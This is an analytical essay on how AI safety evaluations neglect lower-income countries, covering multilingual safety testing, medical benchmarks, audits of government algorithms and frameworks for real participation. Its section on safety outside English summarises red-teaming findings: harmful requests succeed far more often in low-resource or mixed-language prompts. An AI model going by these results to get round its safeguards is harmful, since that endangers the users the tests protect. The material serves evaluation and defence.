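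Suppose an East African government opens a testing office with six staff. If they spend a month measuring how well a new model can hack, they will probably repeat work a larger institute has already done, whereas a month testing the chatbot will teach them something nobody else knows. The opposite choice makes sense for the British institute, which has access to unreleased models but no special knowledge of East African clinics. Each office could sensibly concentrate on a different kind of test, as long as the overall agenda had room for both.

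Some tests would serve both purposes. A set of Swahili questions about poisons could show whether a model's safeguards fail outside English and whether the health chatbot gives dangerous advice. But the two purposes compete for attention, because a summit declaration or a yearly report has limited space. When the Safety Report narrowed its scope to frontier risks, bias and privacy lost their space in it, though budgets for testing them were not necessarily cut.

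### Would the public choose the same risks?

Officials' speeches are poor evidence of what their populations want. The Geneva meeting drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. But organisations had to be accredited, and nobody could attend purely as a private individual, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One invited expert, Geetha Raju, could not get a visa in time, said a colleague from an Indian research centre who spoke at the safety session instead.

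Governments also have reasons to prefer some tests to others. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police say facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists worry about what else the police might do with the cameras. A government in that position may be more willing to demand tests of American chatbots than of its own cameras. Pakistan, South Africa and Costa Rica did not ask outsiders to examine their own surveillance or welfare systems. Brazil's delegate came closer, calling for independent auditing and for governments as well as companies to check their systems for harm.

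In their joint statement, two civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, complained instead that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Costa Rica made a similar complaint about concentration. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* gives the two groups' membership as 45 and 26 organisations respectively.

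Interviews with people who use AI at work suggest a more hopeful mood. For University of California, Berkeley, research described in *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about large language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks and to describe their effects as positive, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were usually more cautious. Where there were too few lawyers, teachers or journalists, the models had started to do some of their work.

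The interviewees' optimism had limits. Some Mexican schools had only one computer, and some teachers said that nobody had told them how to use the models. Popken and Raman also warn that ambitious use can make harm more likely and more serious. A person without a lawyer is less likely to notice a chatbot's legal mistake than a lawyer who uses the same chatbot to save time. Enthusiasm for AI could therefore be a reason for more deployment testing.

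These interviews can't establish which risks the public would choose. The researchers interviewed an average of just over two people per country, across three professions, and asked how they used AI, not which dangers they would test first. Popken and Raman also count Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich, as part of the Global South. Both of their legal examples come from rich states, so the pattern may differ for lawyers in Malawi.

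Institutions may have other worries. The head of the World Meteorological Organization said in Geneva that its members, the national weather services, had named equitable access as their main concern about AI in a recent survey. She didn't give the number of replies or the survey's wording, and a weather service that wants better forecasting models has an obvious interest in access.

Priorities are also likely to differ between poorer countries. Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, a series of articles and events, includes an article on how the environmental costs of AI infrastructure conflict with the needs of Pacific islands, while its article on Africa is about building regional capacity. Testers would learn more from a survey that made people choose between priorities. Most people would agree that a health chatbot should be safe and that AI shouldn't help anyone build a weapon,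 so it would be more useful to ask a farmer in Bangladesh and a shopkeeper in Kenya how they would divide a fixed testing budget between the two.

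## What do evaluations miss in lower-income countries?

Researchers have measured several gaps in existing tests. The clearest evidence concerns languages other than English, medical advice, and software that governments use to make decisions about people.

### Safety behaviour outside English

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and most tests of that training are in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even widely written languages got little attention. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were only in English. German and Japanese speakers therefore also have too few tests in their languages, although developers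 have more reason to help them because they include many paying customers.

Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2023. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) recounts that one team that year reported a 79 per cent success rate for harmful requests to GPT-4 in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training AI). *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced what it calls the first multilingual safety benchmark, covering ten languages. An overview for policymakers, *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), still found a large gap in safety between a handful of dominant languages and many others. One explanation is that safety work in other languages starts later and gets fewer resources. According to *Position: Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026), this work often relies on translated datasets, with fewer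 human raters and less red-teaming.

More recent results differ widely between models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares five models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101) never refused a Yoruba prompt, though they refused many English ones. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages well and rarely gave harmful answers in any of them.

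All five models were more than a year old when the study appeared, so the results don't cover the newest systems, but they may still apply to the models many people use. A start-up in Lagos, for example, can keep running a free model like Llama long after its developer has released a better one.

A missing refusal is also hard to interpret. Some models produced little harmful content in Yoruba because they barely understood the question, and a test that counted only harmful answers would have rated them as safe. The study therefore recommends publishing a comprehension rate next to every refusal rate. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly criticizes existing multilingual benchmarks because they can count bad grammar as a safety failure. It adds that counting refusals misses cases where a model agrees with a dangerous idea. For example, a user might write that she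 has stopped taking her malaria tablets because a herbal tea works better, and the model might congratulate her.

The scoring tool can also change the size of the gap. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests refusals in ten African languages and in English translations of the same prompts. With a standard automated evaluator, models refused few unsafe prompts in most of the African languages and more in English, though Amharic and Swahili were partial exceptions. When the researchers used their own evaluator instead, they counted more refusals in the African languages, possibly in part because it could read long answers without cutting them off. Some of the apparent gap may therefore have come from the evaluator, a problem that also arose in the Network's joint tests.

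People in many countries also mix languages within a sentence, which most benchmarks don't test. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that harmful requests succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in plain English and about 69 per cent in mixed-language text, rising above 90 per cent for some Arabic and Hindi mixtures. In a test it describes covering 11 cultures, small and medium-sized models had acceptable scores for toxic language but gave answers that local reviewers found insulting or harmful. In a third study, factual corrections made to models in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

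These are large effects, but the paper is a short summary of the researchers' own earlier studies, and it doesn't identify the models that produced the 69 per cent. It also reports that one repair that didn't need full retraining recovered about 80 per cent of the safety lost to mixed language, so at least part of the problem is fairly easy to fix once someone has looked for it.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about the cause of unsafe answers in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It examines how models internally represent harmful prompts in these languages, comparing literal translations with versions adapted to local culture. The two versions had similar representations, but both were at most weakly connected to the patterns associated with safety in English. The paper describes this as a correlation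 and doesn't claim that it causes the unsafe answers.

A model can also fail people by refusing harmless questions, and on this measure newer commercial models do better. *HealMed* (2026) measured such refusals on medical questions in nine languages, with 3,600 answers per model. GPT-4o refused 2 per cent of questions in Zulu and 1.5 per cent in Swahili but none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent overall, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right.

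The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the developers' industry body, acknowledges that safety training can weaken outside English. It also warns that translating a test is not enough, because the test should fit the institutions and threats where people use the model. The brief is about weapons and serious cyberattacks, so there is reason to include more languages even in an agenda limited to frontier risks.

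### Medical advice

Some errors in health advice start with translation, a problem Chandran (2026) raised in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, a report for the news site Rest of World. Digital Trends' summary of the report gives two examples from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". According to Orembo, the UN scientific panel also cited the insecticide error in its preliminary report.

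A nurse would probably notice an instruction to inject insecticide but might not notice that a leaflet describes the wrong disease, so the smallpox error could be more dangerous. The examples are a good reason to test medical advice in Tigrinya, but they don't show how bad that advice usually is. Neither account gives an error rate, and a fault in translation software doesn't prove that a current chatbot would make the same one.

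The dispute over HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations, is about the test's content, not its language. According to *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger set of medical tests, a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that doctors had listed. A group of 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, and an automated judge uses them to award or deduct points.

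Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench's criteria depend on doctors' opinions instead of stronger clinical evidence. This could build the habits of one region or one doctor into the definition of a good answer. They also find too little on neglected tropical diseases, such as sleeping sickness and leprosy, and point to conflicts with regional treatment guidelines. According to Adan and colleagues, the critique came from the Kenyan organisation Qhala and faults HealthBench for Western clinical assumptions. A criterion might give points for sending a patient for a scan the same day, even if the nearest scanner is a day's journey away.

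The Kenyan team worked from published documents, including guidelines from Kenya, South Africa and the World Health Organization, and did not run any models. Their critique can therefore show that HealthBench includes little about some diseases, but not that any model gives bad advice about them.

Their alternative would tie each scoring criterion to a particular version of a clinical guideline, give more weight to recommendations with better evidence, and let local circumstances override the usual answer. This would be difficult because somebody would have to choose between guidelines and keep the test up to date. Qhala's *Beyond the Benchmark* mentions a study that found frontline health workers in Kenya using over 90 guidelines. Mutisya and 23 co-authors had already set out a method for building such a test in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan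 Primary Care* (2025).

*Beyond the Rubric* (2025), a study from India, gives more direct evidence that HealthBench can misjudge a local service. It concerns Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers women's questions about sexual and reproductive health in a poor community in Mumbai. The researchers found 637 relevant questions in HealthBench and analysed the 330 that needed only one reply. The scoring rules repeatedly marked answers as wrong that the researchers considered right for these women. They call the study preliminary, and their conclusion rests on their own reading of the answers. The study doesn't show whether the women were better off with the answers that lost points.

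Some of HealthBench's faults are not specific to lower-income countries. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation for Japan, describes a case in which a 50-year-old asks which cancer screenings to have. Two criteria, worth seven points each, rewarded advice on topics such as blood pressure, vaccinations and hearing tests, while others penalised answers that strayed from the question. A language model helped to find such contradictions, but only doctors noticed criteria that were clinically redundant or too specific. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for not covering China's own guidelines, which is closer to the Kenyan complaint.

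The criticism that the criteria are mere opinion looks weaker for a later version of the test, HealthBench Professional. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the 985 clinical criteria in that version and found that an authoritative guideline supported 881 of them (89 per cent) and contradicted only 28. An AI model did much of the matching, and the researchers lowered the figure to 86 per cent to allow for its errors. However, the Kenyans criticised a different test, and a criterion that matches one country's guideline may conflict with another's.

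Even when a test neglects a country's diseases, the models may do no worse than the care available there. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, doctors rated answers to 507 written cases from Kenya without knowing who had written each one. Five models scored higher than Kenyan clinicians in 9 of 11 areas. For agreement with guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. Written cases probably favour models, which produce long, tidy answers quickly and don't have to examine a patient. Still, a health ministry deciding whether to offer a chatbot would learn more from this comparison than from a HealthBench score.

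### Systems that governments already use

Public-sector systems in poorer countries get even less testing than chatbots. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no published audits from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

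These two totals don't give an audit rate, because nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are still running, and some of the audits examined commercial services, such as face recognition sold in India. The audit count is also uncertain. The paper puts it at roughly ten to fifteen under the strictest definition, but names only eight audits, two of them unpublished. Even if the true number were twice as high, almost all of these public systems would still lack a published audit.

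The unreleased child-welfare audit shows what an outside examination can find. The system combines 280 pieces of information about a child and their family into a risk score, and suggests an alert for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores. The score estimated how likely a child was to enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, although officials described it as the child's risk of harm. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best.

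The system had a reported AUC of 0.94. AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a model ranks people. Given a randomly chosen child who was separated from their family and another who was not, a model with an AUC of 0.94 gives the separated child the higher score 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This score doesn't mean that 94 per cent of alerts are correct.

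Only about 3 in every 1,000 children were separated from their families, and the system caught 73 per cent of those cases at its alert threshold. The counts below are calculated from these figures for a group of 100,000 children.

| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The system finds 219 of the 300 cases and misses 81. But about 4 per cent of its 5,000 alerts are correct, so a caseworker who visited 100 flagged families would find about four in which the predicted separation occurred.

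AUC depends on how well the model distinguishes the two groups, not on their relative sizes, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right that the rarity of separation inflates it. If separation were ten times as common and the model kept the same threshold and error rates, the AUC would stay the same, but the share of alerts that were correct would rise to about 32 per cent. The problem with the AUC is that it doesn't show how many alerts are wrong, which a caseworker needs to know.

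Whether 4 per cent is acceptable depends on what follows an alert. A flagged child is still about 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child. If the alert leads to an offer of childcare or money, most of the 4,781 other families lose little and some may benefit, but if it leads to an investigation, thousands of families face suspicion because of a wrong prediction. Missed cases also matter, because a caseworker who trusts the figure of 0.94 may ignore a child without an alert.

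The auditors found other faults that the AUC could not show. The developers had excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without information about their parents, from the training and test data, but the system scored them anyway. The developers had also removed Indigenous status from the model, yet Indigenous children still got higher risk scores than others. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. This could reflect real danger within some families, or it could mean that one contact with the agency makes the next more likely.

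The designers of Robot Laura, the hospital system in Brazil, deliberately made it overestimate the risk of death so that it would miss fewer patients in danger. In the 2,874 records the auditors used from one hospital in southern Brazil, 67.9 per cent of the system's high-risk predictions for men aged 18 to 39 were correct, compared with 39.3 per cent for women of the same age. It also missed younger women in danger 1.43 times as often as the comparison group, above the auditors' limit of 1.25.

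Younger women therefore had more false alarms and more missed danger. Staff who learn that alerts for these women are often wrong may respond more slowly to the correct ones. But the evidence comes from one hospital in 2021, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report how many younger women were in the records. If few of them died, a handful of cases could change the percentages considerably.

Eticas sells audits, and its paper recommends that funders require more of them. Most of the paper's evidence comes from Eticas's own projects, which depended on funders willing to commission them. Besides the audits, the firm carried out thirteen shorter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and reports finding important risks in every system. A firm with an interest in finding faults might count minor problems as faults. But some of its examples are specific enough to be useful. A service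 giving farming advice in Kenya and India had checked its answers against a prepared set of questions, but it had no organised defence against people manipulating the chatbot's instructions.

### Would local priorities have caught these failures?

A Nigerian official with enough influence over the evaluation agenda could have added Yoruba to the list of languages years ago, but that would not have guaranteed a useful test. If the test counted only harmful answers, a model that could not understand Yoruba might have passed. Influence over priorities can get a language included, but evaluators also need better methods and reviewers who speak the language to tell a safe answer from a confused one.

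Doctors from 60 countries helped to write HealthBench and set its topics, but this didn't prevent the complaints from Kenya, India and China. There were only about four doctors per country on average, so diseases that matter mainly in some regions could still get little space. Kenyan health workers choosing topics for their own clinics would probably have asked for more tropical diseases, but a careful editor anywhere could have fixed the contradictory advice on cancer screening.

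The national government already controlled the child-welfare system, and the ministry responsible for it took part in the audit. Giving that government more influence would not have corrected the misleading use of AUC. A statistician in any country could have calculated the number of false alerts from the rate of separation, the detection rate and the threshold. It is also routine to check whether the training data included every group that the system scored, and to break down results by age and sex, which is how the auditors found Robot Laura's weakness with younger women.

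The choice of what to predict was a different kind of mistake, because better statistics would only have made the system predict the wrong thing more accurately. Social workers, or adults who had been through the protection system as children, could have pointed out that many children suffer serious harm without being separated from their families, and that some of them never come to the agency's attention. To catch the mistake, the ministry would have had to let people with this kind of experience challenge the target before the developers built the model.

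The model gave high-risk predictions to citizens 1.62 times as often as to foreign children, but many migrant children lacked a national identity number and were probably missing from the government's records. An organisation that worked with migrant families could have warned the auditors about this, but someone would still have had to estimate how many children were missing to determine how badly the system was failing them.

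## What separates real participation from token consultation?

A ministry can invite social workers to discuss a risk score, note their objections and then build the score exactly as planned. American city governments treated poor residents in much the same way in the 1960s. Sherry Arnstein saw this in 1967 and 1968 as chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, according to Gaber's history of her work.

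*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power. It distinguished the ritual of taking part from the power to affect the outcome, and that distinction is still the simplest test of whether a consultation is real.

### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win support for a plan or to correct residents' behaviour. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein calls tokenism. Residents hear about the plan, comment on it or sit on an advisory committee, but officials still make the decision. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which residents negotiate the plan, hold most of the votes or run the programme themselves.

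One of her examples of informing comes from Providence, Rhode Island. Elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the plan put four playgrounds in the white district and two in the black one. When black representatives objected, a city official gave a long technical answer about land costs. Most of the residents did not understand it, but they approved the plan. Almost all of them were attending three to five meetings a week, so attendance figures would have made the programme look very participatory.

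Residents did better in Philadelphia, where the city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for federal money and then asked community leaders to endorse it. After the leaders threatened a protest, they got a couple of weeks to review the text. They rewrote the section on participation, and the city submitted their version word for word. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff, and a veto over plans before they reached the city council. Five members out of eleven can be outvoted, so the veto and the money probably mattered more, though the council could still reject the final plan.

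Philadelphia was unusual. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry demands from residents had forced the city to negotiate.

Arnstein's ladder is too harsh on consultation, as her own account of Denver shows. Planners there thought residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions. The residents had no vote, but their answer changed the plan, although less open-minded planners could have ignored them.

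The national nominees to the *International AI Safety Report* are on the placation rung, since the writers can disregard their comments. Nominees from rich countries have the same limited role, so the inequality is in who gets to write the report.

Arnstein warned that real programmes might have 150 rungs, and that neither residents nor officials are a single bloc. A country can also be on several rungs at once. Its researchers might be partners in writing Swahili questions but hear about the scoring rule only after someone else has chosen it.

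### Who decides what is on the table?

Surveys in poor American neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers wanted small playgrounds, but Arnstein points out that most of the women didn't know what else they could ask for. If free health insurance had been among the options, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking women in Nairobi to rank ten harms listed in its own policy. It would learn which of the ten worried them most, but nothing about harms missing from the list.

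*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) sets out four questions to ask about any project: why it involves people, what is open to their input, who takes part and in what form. The study reviewed 80 research papers that described their work as participatory AI, and included interviews with 12 of the researchers who wrote them. Most projects consulted people about particular details but did not let them make the key design decisions. Since these projects all claimed to be participatory, ordinary AI projects probably give people even less say.

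The researchers interviewed for the study often wanted to give the people affected more power but lacked the time or money. Many projects therefore used stand-ins for them, including algorithms. For the Swahili health chatbot, the invented example from earlier, a team could ask a language model to play a pregnant woman. That would be cheap, but the model might never mention that her husband reads her messages. The study covers the design of AI systems, so it doesn't show how often people who help with safety tests get to make real decisions.

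Involving people from many countries in a project doesn't necessarily give them a say in its purpose. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that researchers have used for years to train and compare image-recognition systems. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped to build it. That is more countries than sent delegations to the UN dialogue in Geneva, but the workers checked pictures for a research team that had already decided what the dataset was for.

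*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts participation as work with short consultations, which can become a performance, and with long-term partnerships that benefit both sides. Much of the work is unpaid, and people often don't know they are doing it, for instance when they pick out photographs to prove to a website that they are human. Sloane and her colleagues want AI companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and offer to pay those who take part. They also warn against "participation-washing", where an organisation uses people's involvement to make its project look more democratic than it is.

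Sloane and colleagues point out that participation also fits badly with the way AI companies grow. A company might consult nurses in Nairobi while developing a health model, then sell it in Lagos, Dhaka and Lima without consulting anyone there, because each new consultation costs money while copying the model costs almost nothing. Their paper is a short argument with examples and doesn't measure how common this is.

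Two of the cases that Birhane and colleagues describe show participants with much more control. In one, more than 400 Masakhane members from over 20 countries worked on machine translation. Nobody had a fixed role, and members voted on public meeting agendas. They produced 46 translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages. They controlled the project but not its results, which companies could use in their own products without giving anything back.

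The other case is from New Zealand, a rich country, where Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They refused to give the recordings to companies. Under their data rules, only Māori people may build technology with the recordings, and it must benefit Māori people directly. Once a group has published all its data, it can no longer bargain by withholding it and must rely on the goodwill of whoever uses it.

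Birhane and her co-authors also list 17 questions for project organisers, including whether participants can ask if the tool should exist at all, withdraw without harm to themselves or their community, and get the organisers to change the plans for evaluating the system. Most of them worked at Google or DeepMind, and Birhane did the research as a DeepMind intern, so these problems are well known inside the companies, but a research paper doesn't commit the companies to address them.

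Similar problems arise between countries. In a 2022 paper, Marie-Therese Png described a "paradox of participation" in which people from the Global South formally join AI governance projects but have no part in setting priorities or allocating resources. Adan and colleagues build on her idea. The "participation paradox" that Hickok and colleagues saw at the New Delhi summit is a version of the same problem.

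### The PAAI framework

Adan and colleagues have turned these concerns into a method for examining AI evaluations. They call it PAAI, after its four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence.

They start with power, which consists of design authority and infrastructure authority, the two kinds of control described earlier. Within design authority, they distinguish "framework authority" (setting the rules of a test) from "content authority" (supplying material under someone else's rules). A midwife who writes questions has only content authority unless she can also add to the list of harms being tested or change how answers are scored.

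In PAAI, evaluators have infrastructure authority if they control the resources for a test and nobody can withdraw those resources at will during the funded period. A foundation's grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own money, but free credits from a technology company count as partial control.

The researchers also look at who can apply for model access or computing power, from which countries, for how long, and with what chance of renewal. They check whether evaluators run the model themselves or only study answers that another institution has collected.

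An adequate evaluation has enough data, computing power and model access to support its conclusions, and it fits the place it is meant to describe. A translated set of 10,000 American medical questions might meet the technical requirements but fit local conditions badly.

Finally, the researchers judge whether an evaluator is independent, meaning that it can choose what to test, publish the results, repeat the test on later models and look for serious faults without risking its access. Adan and colleagues record authorship separately, because someone named as an author may still be unable to run the test again.

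Combining the two kinds of authority gives four arrangements, which the paper calls configurations. The last column applies each one to the invented chatbot.

| Configuration | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly or entirely others | Others | Midwives translate questions and label answers for the developer's own test |
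| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | Midwives design a test but need the developer's free credits to run it |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | A Kenyan university designs a test and runs it on its own computers until the money runs out |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The university runs a test that a foreign institute wrote |

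Each arrangement needs a different remedy. More free credits would help the midwives who designed their own test, at least until the credits expired, but not the midwives who only label answers, who need a say in the design.

PAAI has several weaknesses. It comes from a preprint by researchers at the University of Oxford, the Centre for AI Security and Access and the University of the Witwatersrand, who work in this field and argue for giving evaluators more control. Three of them coded every case separately and settled differences by discussion, but they don't report how often they disagreed. They also seem to apply one rule inconsistently. Free credits count as partial control under the rule, but they coded Masakhane's Uhura benchmark, which ran on free credits from OpenAI, as entirely under external control.

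The main finding is also partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They report that independence follows control of infrastructure, but being able to run and repeat a test is part of what they mean by independence. They say their African cases show something beyond the definition, because teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. But their appendix defines partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that a provider can withdraw, so a team with full control of the design and borrowed computers could hardly get any other grade. PAAI is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence about what makes evaluators independent.

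### Minimum conditions for an independent test

AEF-1, a December 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers a narrower subject. Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations on its launch event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*.

As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a particular evaluation. Evaluators should be able to ask the model any question and, ideally, study its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results, and be open about how they did the work.

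AEF-1 is for evaluators who already have a model to test, so an institute in Kampala that can't get access to one has nothing to assess against the standard. Adan and colleagues add that the organisations that wrote such standards mostly had the necessary infrastructure already, so the standards may be built around conditions that poorer institutions can't meet. A funder could treat AEF-1 as a list of what its grant has to pay for. Simply lowering the requirements wouldn't solve the problem, because a rushed test with poor access is weak evidence in any country.

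### Eight criteria that outsiders can check

Together, these works suggest eight criteria for judging whether people have a real part in an evaluation. An outsider should be able to check each one from published documents.

| Criterion | Evidence that the organisers met it | Evidence that they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dated invitations from before the choice of harms and methods | First contact after a full draft or the model's release |
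| Agenda power | A written right to add, change or block a harm or a task | A fixed list for participants to rank or comment on |
| Pay | A budget for participants' time and for advisers they choose themselves | Unpaid work, or travel costs only |
| Access | Participants' own model access and computing power, on written terms | Participants saw only answers that others had collected |
| Scoring | Participants helped to write the scoring rule, and speakers of each language checked the automated judge | The organisers chose the rule and the judge alone |
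| Right to publish | A contract that lets participants publish separately, including bad results | A sponsor or lead institution can block publication |
| Duty to respond | A public list of proposals, with a decision and reasons for each | A count of participants and a note of thanks |
| Continuity | Funding for several years and a right to reuse the data and tools | Access and funding that end with the project |

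Adan and colleagues propose stronger versions of some of these criteria for joint tests between countries. Each participant would lead testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and would have direct access to the models instead of going through the lead institution.

The evidence needed to tell real participation from token consultation is often missing. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reports on AI evaluations, would supply some of it. The template covers how the organisers selected the evaluators, how much they paid them, what access, time and computing power the evaluators had, and whether there was a channel for feedback. Without such a report, an outsider often can't tell whether participants had an unwritten right or no right at all. The fair verdict is then "unknown", although organisers who repeatedly leave out this information deserve some suspicion.

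Adding up the criteria would be misleading because they are not equally important. Suppose a developer pays a Swahili translator well, gives her a three-year contract and lets her publish what she likes, but decides alone which harms to test for and never answers her suggestions. She has a good job but no real say in the agenda. Participation needs either agenda power or a duty to respond to be more than paid work. The duty to respond is weaker because organisers can still refuse every proposal, though they must do so publicly and give reasons.

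Changes to the final test are also an unreliable sign of influence. Organisers may add a harm that a participant suggested because they were going to add it anyway. Participants with a strong veto may never use it, because the organisers consult them first to avoid a dispute. The best evidence is a case where the two sides disagreed and the participants got their way, or at least got a serious answer. Organisers could show such cases by publishing the draft from before the consultation next to the final version.

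### Do participants speak for the people affected?

People who join a consultation are rarely typical of those the system affects. A 1968 government study of Model Cities found that the residents who took part came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the poorest. Birhane and colleagues write that the worst-off usually miss out, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. In AI testing, an English-speaking researcher in Nairobi is much easier to invite than a farmer who speaks only Turkana.

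This objection matters more when participants settle trade-offs than when they supply facts. A participant doesn't have to represent anybody to supply a useful fact. If one woman says she shares a phone with her husband, testers can add the privacy risk to their list and then find out how common it is. But five invited experts have no right to decide for everybody else how many families a child-protection system may wrongly flag in order to find one more child in danger. The organisers could put that question to a panel drawn at random from the population, a method that Delgado and colleagues describe, or leave it to elected politicians.

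Birhane and her co-authors prefer elected institutions for matters of serious public concern, especially where the state can use force. A company's focus group can't authorise police cameras. But elected bodies can neglect people too. Arnstein quotes Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor part of New York with 450,000 people. It got no federal urban renewal money in the programme's first 15 years, and it got its first Congressman in 1968 only after a lawsuit. A national government with a seat in an AI body may therefore not raise the problems of its poorest regions, so there is a good case for hearing from those regions directly as well.

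### Who carries the cost?

Participation takes time, and small institutions have the least to spare. If one of the six staff at an East African testing office spends the year commenting on other people's drafts, the office loses a sixth of its capacity, whereas a large institute would lose very little. Birhane and colleagues add that participants need to learn a great deal before they can question a technical decision, and that this burden can affect who joins and why.

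Language is part of the difficulty. *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports on an event before the New Delhi summit, where speakers noted that engineers talk about risk in technical terms while human rights advocates use legal ones. The paper also describes a power gap between technical and non-technical groups, in addition to the gap between rich and poor countries. An advocate who can't follow an argument about error rates is in much the same position as the residents of Providence.

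Paying participants helps, but giving them access to independent experts may help more. Philadelphia's residents used their monthly budget to employ their own planners and organisers, and they paid their leaders $7 for each meeting. A health charity asked to comment on an AI test could use a grant to hire a statistician who answers to the charity, not the developer. Whoever runs the consultation could also reduce the work for small institutions by sending them only the two or three decisions that affect them. But whoever runs it would then be choosing which decisions those were, so the institutions would need the right to see the full list and ask for others.

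Some institutions will reasonably decide to do little. A testing office might prefer to translate one dataset and spend the rest of the year on its own country's welfare system. Adan and colleagues admit that their documents don't show whether a role was chosen or imposed. Canada, a rich country, ran no models in the Network's joint tests either, perhaps by choice. A small role on its own is therefore weak evidence of exclusion. The lead institutions could remove much of the doubt by recording which roles they offered and which ones members turned down. A refusal would still be hard to interpret if the offer didn't include funding for the larger role.

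### Does wider participation make tests worse?

Critics of community control in the 1960s said that it cost more, was less efficient and clashed with professional standards, and Arnstein took these arguments seriously. One evaluation of Model Cities, by the private firm OSTI, found that even residents who wrote the plans themselves had too little time and expert help to produce anything but very traditional ideas. People who have the right to decide but lack the means to prepare may make poor decisions. OSTI's finding supports giving them more time and better advice at least as much as leaving them out.

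AI evaluators face similar limits. The UK AI Security Institute reports that when members of the Network discussed open questions in testing, they noted that evaluators have limited money, people and time and have to set priorities. If each of ten countries adds 500 questions in its own language, the organisers have to find people to check 5,000 answers for every model. They might check each answer less carefully, or finish after the developer has released the model. A test of whether a new model can help with a cyberattack may have to be ready within weeks, and a long consultation about its design would make it less useful.

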